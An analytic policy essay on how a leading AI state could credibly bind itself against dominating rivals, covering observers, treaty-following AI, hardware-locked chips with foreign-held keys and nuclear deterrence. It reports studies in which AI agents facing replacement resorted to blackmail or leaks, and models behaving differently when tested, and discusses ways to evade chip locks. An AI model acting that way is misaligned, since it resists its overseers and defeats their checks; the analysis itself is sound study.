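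### When dominance is weeks away

In Patell and Guest's game, the rival waits only if *p*, the chance that the leader turns aggressive, is at most c/V_B. Suppose observers would warn the rival in time with probability *q*. After a warning, the rival goes to war and loses c instead of V_B. It can then afford to wait if

p ≤ c / [qc + (1 − q)V_B]

In the earlier example, where war means a loss of 20 and domination a loss of 1,000, observers have to be very reliable to make much difference.

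| Chance of a timely warning | Largest chance of an aggressive leader that the rival can accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if a war after the warning would be no worse for the rival than a war today.

The leader also chooses when to expel the observers, so it can try to make the expulsion come too late to serve as a warning. If rivals need eight weeks to respond, the leader can let the observers stay until it is four weeks from dominance. The observers then help only if they recognise the danger before they have to leave, or if their presence has kept the leader from starting its most threatening work.

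METR's assessment was public about twelve weeks after its staff arrived, which was quick for careful research but would be too slow for foreign observers in a national laboratory. Faster progress also shortens the warning time, because if the pace doubles, a year's work takes six months.

Resident observers could report every day, and their government could treat a missed report as a warning. Other countries could also agree in advance on penalties if the leader shut the observers out. TSMC might stop delivering chips, or a country hosting the leader's chips might cut their power. Agreeing in advance would save weeks of debate, but it would make false alarms more dangerous. Countries regularly expel each other's diplomats for spying, and a leader might expel an observer for the same reason without planning to dominate anyone. The agreement would therefore have to let the observer's government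 send a replacement within a day or two, and penalize the leader only if it refused to admit one.

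## The view that only giving up a capability binds

Resident observers can report that the leader has begun a bid for domination, but they can't slow the bid down. Penalties might deter the leader, but most of them matter less once it has grown enormously rich. One response is to ask the leader to give up the means of domination in advance. It would then have to build a weapon before using it, however rich it had become.

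A good reputation is a poor substitute for giving up a capability. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that if the stakes rise over time, almost every player would rather be honest while the stakes are low, whatever it plans to do later. Leskelä writes about bargaining between AI systems, but the argument also applies to states.

### How long a sacrifice lasts

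*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is either very costly or impossible. Public pledges, escrow and trade are incentive-changing commitments because they make backing out costly. A capability-removing commitment makes it impossible for the leader to back out, at least for a time. Patell and Guest think such a commitment would completely reassure any rival that was confident the leader had carried it out.

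A state can usually rebuild a capability it has given up, so giving one up differs from making a pledge only in degree. It is little more than a pledge if the leader can restore the capability in a day, but if restoring it takes twenty years, today's governments can treat it as gone. The commitment holds only while the leader would need longer to rebuild than its rivals would need to respond.

Suppose the leader agrees not to own a data centre large enough to train its most dangerous kind of AI, and its rivals would need two months to notice a new one and six more to agree on a response and carry it out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. If training the forbidden system took another three, the leader would have it after seven months, one month before its rivals could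 complete their response.

A larger site would take longer. The fastest plan that Finke cites for a one-gigawatt data centre takes 12 months. If the forbidden system needed a site of that size, the leader would have the system after 15 months, and its rivals could act seven months before then. Both examples assume that the leader has enough chips in storage. Building a chip factory first would take several more years.

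A narrow margin is dangerous when the prize is large. Suppose domination is worth 1,000 to the leader, and the leader would lose 20 in a war if its rivals responded in time. If they are certain to respond in time, the leader loses 20 by starting to rebuild, however valuable domination is. This is the great advantage of giving up a capability over facing a penalty, which has to grow with the prize. But if the leader has more than about a 2 percent chance (20/1,020) of finishing first, rebuilding is worth the risk. If domination is worth only 40, the leader needs a chance of more than one in three.

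### Pacific islands without fortresses

In 1921, Japan knew that the United States could afford to build more warships than any other country. At a conference in Washington that November, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smallest share partly because of Article XIX, which limited bases in the Pacific.

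Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty barred the United States from building new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines, Guam, Wake or the Aleutians, and from enlarging the bases it already had there. Britain accepted the same limit for Hong Kong, and Japan for Formosa and several other island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. An American fleet would therefore have to sail roughly 5,000 miles from Hawaii to fight in Philippine waters, with no strong base nearby for repairs. The United States kept one of the world's two largest navies but gave up much of its ability to use it against Japan.

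The limit held for almost 15 years. Finke explains that members could leave after about 14 years, without giving a reason, if they gave two years' notice. Japan, the weaker state, ended the treaty. Its navy wanted equality with the Americans, so Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

The United States was slow to build the bases. In 1938, a navy board recommended a major base on Guam, but the next year the House of Representatives refused to fund even harbour improvements. Japan attacked in December 1941, five years after the limit expired, and Guam surrendered within three days.

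Those five years overstate how long rebuilding had to take, because Congress was not really trying. After American forces recaptured Guam in August 1944, they turned it into a huge base so fast that the commander of the Pacific Fleet moved his headquarters there within six months. Rivals should therefore estimate how long a leader in a hurry would take to rebuild.

### Cities without missile defences

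The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 amendment reduced this to one site each. The limits left most of their cities exposed to the other side's missiles. Both governments accepted this because a state that could shoot down retaliatory missiles might be more willing to strike first.

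The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited large radars as well as interceptors, because the radars take much longer to build. In 1983, American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty. The radar was still unfinished in September 1989, when the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it, so the United States had six years to respond. The Soviet Union admitted the violation the next month. An AI agreement could likewise limit whatever the leader would need longest to replace, which is probably its chip factories.

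The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years. Either side could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue states", and the United States left in June 2002. Russia was then weak and could do little to stop the withdrawal. It responded the next day by abandoning START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

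This is how pessimists expect a dominant state to behave. But leaving the treaty did not make American cities safe from Russia. The United States installed its first interceptor in Alaska in 2004 and had only 44 by the end of 2017, while Russia had well over a thousand warheads ready to launch. The treaty was only part of the reason the cities had been vulnerable. The defense against a large missile attack that the United States gave up by signing it would have been extremely difficult to build anyway, and might have been impossible.

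These cases and the AI examples give a rough idea of the scale.

| What the state gives up | How long it needs to get it back |
|---|---|
| An AI model's training to refuse some requests, if the state holds the model's weights | Hours or days |
| A very large AI data centre, if it has the chips | 4–12 months |
| A factory for the most advanced chips | 3–4 years |
| A major naval base on Guam | More than 5 years in peacetime, about 6 months in wartime |
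| A defence against a large missile attack | More than 20 years so far |

### AI systems that can't or won't help

A leader could build AI systems that lack the skills needed for domination, such as designing new weapons or conducting devastating cyberattacks. Patell and Guest warn that these skills may appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove or suppress them. Locks built into chips might help enforce such a limit, but engineers would need several years to develop them.

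A system could also have the skills but refuse to use them, even when its own government asked. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that generally obey their government but refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for parts of the treaty that its plan might breach and compare the plausible interpretations. If the treaty was unclear, the agent might consult other international law or the rulings of an agreed tribunal. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that was higher than the treaty allowed.

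This could make some intrusive inspections unnecessary. It would also restore some of the safeguard that governments lose when AI agents replace soldiers and officials. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry about "henchmen", agents that break a treaty without orders to help their government. Other countries could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would find its promises harder to defend.

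AI systems can already draw on a lot of international law. In a 2025 competition for law students, judges gave AI-written briefs average to superior scores without knowing that AI had written them. But Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which models described the right method for identifying a rule of international law but then did not use it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the proposal's assumption that an AI system can reflect on a legal issue and decide to refuse.

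A government could also leave the agent's reasoning intact but lie to it about the facts. The UN Charter allows self-defence, so a false report that a rival had attacked might make a forbidden operation look lawful to the agent. Or the government could give the work to another department whose agents don't follow the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise this second loophole, which the parties could close by making the treaty cover every agent the state uses, or even every agent on its territory.

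### Weapons that can only defend

Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. These are weapons with built-in limits on attack. In the most ambitious version, a weapon could fire only after its sensors had detected aggression by an adversary. A simpler missile might disable itself if it entered a rival's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain officers, not the state that owns the weapons.

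Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal, and if the rival could check that nobody had removed the limits or built ordinary weapons as replacements. They would also have to be hard to fool. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, while a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would have a reason to push for conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A missile that only has to detect its own location would be easier to agree on than one that has to determine who started a war.

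A more basic problem, raised by the reasoning behind the ABM Treaty, is that a perfect missile defence would let the leader attack with its other weapons and block the retaliation. A rival might therefore fear a purely defensive system more than another thousand missiles. Active shields could still help if both sides had them, because each could then defend itself, but they could make domination easier if only the leader had them.

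### Punishment without a punisher

Another proposal is to disable some of the leader's own assets automatically if it carries out a first strike. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that would cut power to important military data centres. They class this as a penalty, because the leader can still attack. The switch avoids one weakness of placing chips abroad, because it doesn't rely on a frightened host government to act.

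The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar device, called snapback. If one of the countries in the deal reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not stop this with a veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

That is a good precedent for an automatic penalty, though against a fairly weak state. But when the United States tried to trigger snapback earlier, in 2020, most Security Council members ignored the attempt, saying it had lost the right to do so when it left the deal. So even an automatic penalty depends on agreement about what counts as a valid trigger.

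A machine could avoid that argument by relying on sensors, but false alarms would be very dangerous. A rival that could fake evidence of an American first strike could use the system to disarm the United States. Leskelä notes that simple automatic commitments are easy for outsiders to understand but work badly when something unexpected happens. Patell and Guest suggest locking the assets for a fixed period instead of destroying them, which would reduce the harm from a mistake but also weaken the penalty.

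### Ways around a limit

If the leader's AI could not design weapons, it might still invent better batteries, lighter materials and software for controlling thousands of delivery drones. Human engineers could combine these into a weapon. To prevent this, the leader would have to restrict AI research much more broadly, and would lose medical and economic advances as well. The restrictions would not affect weapons it had already built.

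The limit could also disappear when one AI system helps to build the next. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor unless it had the same limit. But if each generation has a 95 percent chance of inheriting the limit intact, the chance that it survives ten generations is only about 60 percent.

Rivals would also need to believe that the limit exists. They would have to establish that the leader's known systems had it, that nobody had altered those systems since the last inspection, and that there were no powerful secret systems. A test can show that a model refused a particular request, but no number of tests can rule out a request that it would accept. Maas and Olasunkanmi also point out that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

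These objections are most damaging to the claim that a behavioural limit makes domination impossible. A weaker limit could still delay it. If removing the limit forced the leader to retrain its best models and redo months of weapons research, rivals would gain those months, but only if they noticed the change when it began.

### Whether built-in behaviour lasts

Developers can change the rules for their models quickly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the company's public description of how its models should behave around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to those boundaries and later remove it.

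Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the revised Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully meet the new version. A rival that read only the published rules could therefore misjudge how the models behave.

A trained refusal might also fail in a crisis. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading AI agents faced being replaced, or found that their company's goals had changed. Some resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct orders not to. A model that ignores an explicit prohibition when it conflicts with a goal might also ignore a treaty.

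Users can cause failures too. Patell and Guest note that people have often got AI systems to do things their developers did not want. Here the user would be the leading state's own government, which could try thousands of differently worded requests without anyone abroad knowing.

Even a reliable refusal restrains a government only if the government can't get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's contracts let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, decided in January 2026 that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

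The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. A federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). A month later, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a separate procurement law. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

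The dispute was about contract terms, so it doesn't show whether a trained refusal would survive government pressure. But the Pentagon could escape the limits without changing Claude's behaviour. Even the California ruling in Anthropic's favour left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI noted in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). To bind the leader, a limit would have to cover every developer whose systems could replace the one that refused. The dispute was at least public, so foreign governments could see that the Pentagon wanted the limits gone.

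### Rules that nobody can change

If nobody, including the leader's own government, could remove a limit, the leader could not retrain its models to escape it. But Patell and Guest warn that people may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and a permanent limit would prevent them from doing so. The same technology could also lock in a dictator's rules, or a well-meant rule that turned out to be a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that binding commitments can enable extortion and leave no way out of a crisis.

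The Washington treaty shows why a state would want an exit. If Article XIX had been permanent, the United States could not have fortified Guam even after Japan left the treaty and began to conquer its neighbours. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI run for five years, with a possible two-year extension. A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

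A notice period also gives rivals more time. In the first data centre example, the leader needed seven months to get the forbidden system and its rivals needed eight to respond. With four months' notice, the rivals would have 11. But a leader that planned to dominate its rivals could start building without giving notice, and they would again respond a month too late.

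## Hardware locks and foreign-held keys on AI chips

A leading state can escape most limits on its AI models by retraining them or switching to another developer's. A lock in the chips would be harder to escape, because every model needs chips to run. If the chips stopped working unless other countries regularly approved their use, those countries would have a veto over that use even though the chips and models stayed in the leading state.

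### How a chip could need foreign consent

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which adds a small second processor to each AI chip and seals the two inside a protective enclosure. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the work.

Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the second processor, called the guarantee processor, so it can record what the chip computes and block whatever its rules forbid. The guarantee processors on thousands of chips could together add up the computing used to train a model and halt the run at an agreed limit. They could also prove to a foreign government, without revealing how the model works, that the run stayed below the limit. The design would be open source so that suspicious governments could look for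 hidden flaws.

The enclosure protects the lock from the chip's owner. If it detects tampering, it erases the secret codes that the chip uses to prove its claims, and can also permanently disable the chip.

AI changes quickly, so the rules have to be updatable. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if it carries digital signatures from the right parties. Each party signs with a secret private key. The chip holds the matching public keys, which can check a signature but can't produce one. An owner who disliked a new rule might not install it, so each version would expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would then stop working.

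No rule built into a chip can identify the computations that would help dominate another country. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that the same computation can find a software flaw for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it. People therefore have to judge whether the leader is keeping its word, and expiring licences would let them act on that judgment. The chip would run only while it had a valid licence, and the key-holders could refuse to sign the next one. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because an owner can block a "stop" signal but can't forge a licence.

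The switch works faster when licences are shorter. If every licence lasts 90 days and all are renewed together, a leader that breaks its word just after a renewal can keep all its chips running for almost three months. If the renewal dates are spread evenly, half the chips stop within 45 days. Daily licences would stop the chips much sooner, but a missed delivery could then shut down a hospital's computers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that licences can arrive by any channel, so even chips with no internet connection could use them. One-way data links could bring frequent licences into a secret site without letting any information out.

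### Three keys out of five

A single foreign key-holder might be bribed or abuse its power, so the chips could require signatures from any *k* of *n* holders. The guarantee processor checks each signature, ignores duplicates, and accepts the licence once it has *k* valid ones. Cryptographers often reserve the term "threshold signature" for schemes in which the holders jointly produce one signature, but both designs require *k* holders to approve a licence.

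Suppose the United States is the leader, and the five key-holders for its chips are the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Brazil. If a licence needs *k* signatures, any 6 − *k* key-holders can block it by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed | Holders needed to block | Can the US, Britain and Japan renew alone? | Can China and Brazil block? | Can China block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
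| 3 of 5 | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

If renewing the licences takes three signatures, the lock does almost nothing for China. The United States and its two allies can renew them without China or Brazil, so the chips stop only if an ally refuses to sign. If three signatures can also change the rules, the United States faces a risk too, because China, Brazil and one disaffected ally could impose new limits on American chips.

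If four signatures are required, China needs only Brazil's help to stop the chips, and the other four can change the rules over American objections only if they all agree. But any other pair could also stop the chips, including Britain and Japan during a trade dispute.

The threshold also affects how easily the leader could escape the lock by stealing keys. Suppose American spies have an independent 30 percent chance of getting each of the four foreign keys. Since the United States already has its own key, it would have about a 35 percent chance of getting the two more it needs under a three-signature rule, and about an 8 percent chance of getting the three more it needs under a four-signature rule. If Britain and Japan sign willingly, however, the United States needs to steal only one key, from China or Brazil, to meet the four-signature rule, and its chance rises to 51 percent. A rival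 should therefore count how many key-holders are independent of the leader.

Different decisions could require different numbers of signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a new rule needs every approver's signature, but a majority can extend the current rules. This prevents one government from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to negotiate. It would also let the United States, Britain and Japan extend the current rules forever, so a rival that wants an off-switch would have to insist on a higher threshold for extensions.

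### Britain's Thor missiles

Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles in a similar way between 1959 and 1963. The Royal Air Force operated 60 American-built Thor missiles at bases in eastern England, and the United States kept custody of their warheads. A launch required a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys. This was a two-of-two lock, so either government could block a launch.

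The dual key gave each ally a veto over those 60 Thor missiles. But the United States had more than 12,000 nuclear weapons in 1959, and Britain had bombers carrying its own bombs, so each could have started a nuclear war without the Thors. Locks on AI chips would have the same weakness if the leading state owned enough unlocked chips.

The American key was also on a British base, where British troops could have taken it by force. A digital key can stay in Beijing or Brasília, so the leader can't get it by overpowering an officer at the data centre. The leader might still try to defeat the lock itself, since it would have the chips in its own buildings for years.

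### Keeping a balance of power

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises a leader could make with locked chips. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead as long as it did not threaten other countries' security, for example by developing ways to neutralise their nuclear weapons. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop it from pulling far ahead.

A leading state would much prefer guaranteeing weaker states' sovereignty to accepting a balance of power, because it would keep most of the benefits of AI. A weaker state has reason to refuse, since by the time someone invents a threatening technology that nobody foresaw, it may be too far behind to object. Aarne and Petrie think it may instead demand a balance of power early, while it still has leverage.

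They list several ways to maintain that balance. The chips could cap the size of training runs, though better algorithms would keep raising what a run of that size can produce. Or the leader could be required to share its best models. Locked chips would help because a rival could run a model privately on its own chips but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back.

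The simplest option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' computing power by withholding licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use the veto often. It would give weaker states a way to make the leader slow down or share. They compare it to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but consider the veto less likely to lead to explosions.

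Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two blocs that can cooperate or race to examine whether states would stay in such an arrangement. If winning the race is worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and breaking the agreement first gives a 75 percent chance of winning, then a chance of catastrophe of about 10 percent is enough to keep both sides in. The result depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If it is worth ten times as much as the existing balance, and defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 87 percent to keep both sides in.

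They also think that agreements based only on verification would usually be more stable than ones that the chips enforce. If one side cheats on a verification agreement, the other can immediately stop complying. If the chips enforce the rules, the honest side remains bound by them while the other cheats. They make an exception for cases in which a short period of cheating could bring a decisive strategic advantage, which is what rivals of a leading AI state fear. But in 2025 they doubted that a cheat could gain such an advantage within the few hours that near-instant verification would allow.

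### Designing a lock that neither side controls

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would help hackers. China published no evidence of a backdoor, but officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

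The complaint may have been partly a bargaining move, since China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Even so, it shows that a government is likely to see a lock as a threat when the other side holds the keys. Chinese officials saw a possible weapon in the tracking that American lawmakers described as a way to catch smugglers. The United States would be just as suspicious of a licence system that China had helped to design.

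Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways around this distrust. Governments could review an existing commercial design, though companies in a hurry to sell chips tend to compromise on security. They could also design a new one together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both, and would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. Aarne and Petrie hope that using two processors would raise the added cost only from about 5 percent of the chip's price to about 10 percent.

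Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be as strong as possible. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that built it could hide a flaw in the licence system and use that flaw to restrict the other's chips.

Even a good design can be compromised during manufacturing, so Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each major bloc on site, independent testing, and detailed examination of about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 63 percent. For a batch of 100, it would be only about 10 percent. Sampling could therefore miss the few bad chips needed to steal a model, but it is good at catching the large numbers needed to escape the lock at scale.

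### How far the technology and the law have got

No AI chip on sale appears to include the full flexHEG design. Some of its parts exist, such as open-source security processors and the features on Nvidia's chips that encrypt data and let others verify a chip's configuration. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne outlined a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. They thought an enclosure that reveals tampering could be ready in one to three years.

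Evidence of tampering is enough for inspectors who only want to know what the chips have done. A lock must also control what the chips do next, so the enclosure has to disable them before the owner can defeat the lock, even when the owner is a powerful state acting openly. Petrie and Aarne leave building such an enclosure as a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether it can be done. Aarne and Petrie accept that early enclosures would not be perfectly secure against someone with unlimited access, so inspectors would still have to visit.

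American law is moving towards a much simpler feature, location checks on exported chips. A chip replies to a signal from a trusted computer, and the delay sets a maximum distance between them, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, combines such delays with other data from the servers.

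On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

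The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

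By July, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills restricting sales to China. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval needed to add the three bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

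The House committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it accept periodic audits in place of signals from the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners will move the evidence before the auditors arrive unless audits are random. The Senate's version comes closer to flexHEGs. It would order a study of tamper prevention and of ways to verify what chips are computing, and the department could later require such features, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

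None of this binds the United States, because the law would cover exported chips and leave the information in American hands. The law could still pay for technology that a binding agreement would need, but it could also make that agreement harder to reach if other governments come to associate chip security with American control.

### Making unlocked chips

The leader's easiest way to escape its commitment may be to make new chips without locks. Suppose it has 10 million locked chips and makes 5 million more each year, and a bid for domination would take 2 million unlocked ones.

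If the state secretly diverts a tenth of its output, it gets 500,000 unlocked chips a year and takes four years to reach the 2 million it needs. If it openly switches all its factories to unlocked chips, it takes about five months. Rivals that need eight months to respond would be too late to stop the open switch.

The key-holders' one quick response is to stop signing licences. Suppose licences last three months and the key-holders refuse all renewals from one month after the switch. The last locked chips stop by the end of the fourth month. By then, the leader has almost 1.7 million unlocked chips, and it reaches 2 million less than a month later. With one-month licences, the locked chips stop by the end of the second month, when the leader has only about 830,000 unlocked chips.

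Leaving would also cut the leader from 12 million working chips to 2 million, and its factories would need two more years to replace the 10 million it lost. Chips held abroad would rarely make up such a large share of its total. After the loss, a rival with 3 million chips would have more computing power than the leader. But if 2 million chips are enough for domination, the leader may not care about losing the other 10 million.

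If the leader's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has recently, these times fall to less than two months for the open switch and about eleven months for the secret diversion, measuring computing power in today's chips.

The secret route is slow but plausible. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A leader might own the factory and so not have to deceive a foreign manufacturer, but it would have to get past foreign inspectors and hide the chips while they ran. Two million H100s would draw about 2.7 gigawatts, which would require more than 130 sites of 20 megawatts each.

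Aarne and Petrie would therefore track chips from the factory onward. An international body would register chip factories, their most important machines, the chips and the data centres, and inspect them at random. Intelligence agencies would watch for AI researchers who suddenly changed their habits and for companies that looked like fronts. The key-holders could refuse to license chips that a government claimed to have lost, and a truly lost chip would do no harm. A treaty could also reward factory workers who reported unlocked chips. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed a bill offering similar rewards to people who report chip smuggling.

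Registration does little to stop a leader from openly switching to unlocked chips. Preventing that requires that the leader be unable to make advanced chips alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no bloc can. The United States still depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so foreign suppliers could agree to make only locked chips for it. Switching would then take many years instead of five months, as long as those suppliers dared to refuse orders for unlocked chips.

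The biggest gap at present is that almost every existing AI chip is unlocked, and the United States already has far more than 2 million. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in locks would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier, counting from when manufacturers start serious work. If they started now, that would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding locks to existing chips would be quicker but less secure. Until its chips have locks, the leader would have to scrap the old ones or let foreigners watch them.

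### Blackmail with the keys

A country that runs its hospitals, banks and power grid on AI would give key-holders great leverage over it. Under the four-signature rule, they could use that leverage even if the United States had broken no promise. China and Brazil could refuse to renew American licences until Washington dropped its tariffs, or China could persuade Brazil to refuse just before an attack on Taiwan.

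A worse abuse becomes possible if the same system covers everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state might secretly bypass the locks on its own chips and then refuse to sign anyone else's licences. Every other country's chips would stop working, giving that state the dominance the system was meant to prevent.

One protection is a baseline level of use that no key-holder can take away. A chip whose authorization had expired could still run small jobs, or models that the parties had already approved as safe. Hospitals could then keep working while the leader's largest research projects stopped. But nobody could force owners to repair a mistake in the baseline later, and a generous baseline would weaken the lock. For example, a model approved for running a power grid might also be useful for planning a war.

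The leader could avoid foreign keys by making what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, setting its own chips to follow a rule for a fixed time with no way to cancel. If it committed for 12 months and renewed every six, rivals would always have at least six months' warning that the rule might lapse. Nobody abroad could blackmail the leader, but its rivals also couldn't stop the chips. They would therefore have to choose the rule well in advance, and a chip can't detect most of the acts they fear.

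### Whether the signatures would hold

A leader that could forge its rivals' signatures could issue itself licences that its chips would accept, without its rivals' consent. Petrie and Aarne advise using signatures designed to resist quantum computers, partly because AI might speed up the development of those machines.

A leader with superior AI might also use it to find a mathematical attack on the signatures, such as one that halves the key strength of the scheme its chips use.

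Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 would cut that work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Established signature schemes would probably be harder to break than new ones, because some rest on simple mathematics that researchers have studied for decades. Chips could also require two signatures based on unrelated problems, so an attacker would have to break both. A leader with superior AI would look for the weakest part, which after these precautions would probably be the enclosure or the software around the signatures.

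If the leader found a weakness in its own chips' locks, it would have a strong reason to keep it secret. Its rivals, with weaker AI, might not find the flaw for years, and they would go on refusing licences that the leader no longer needed. They could ask for regular changes to the signature scheme, but each change has to reach the chips as a signed update, which the leader could fake if it could already forge those signatures.

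## The view that nuclear retaliation still restrains any leader

A leader that defeated the locks on its own chips would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Schelling described the balance of terror as a modern exchange of hostages, and the leader's cities are already among the hostages. If advanced AI can't protect those cities from retaliation, no state could dominate a nuclear-armed rival, and people who worry about binding an all-powerful state overestimate how powerful it could become.

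Fearon, whose theory explains why promises between states fail, defends this view in a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Fearon doubts that AGI will take this ability away, even from a state without its own AGI.

Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces, which depended on its population and wealth. Nuclear weapons broke that link because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and still can't make North Korea stop building them. On this reasoning, even if an AI boom multiplied the leading state's economy,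 that state could not conquer a country able to destroy its cities in return.

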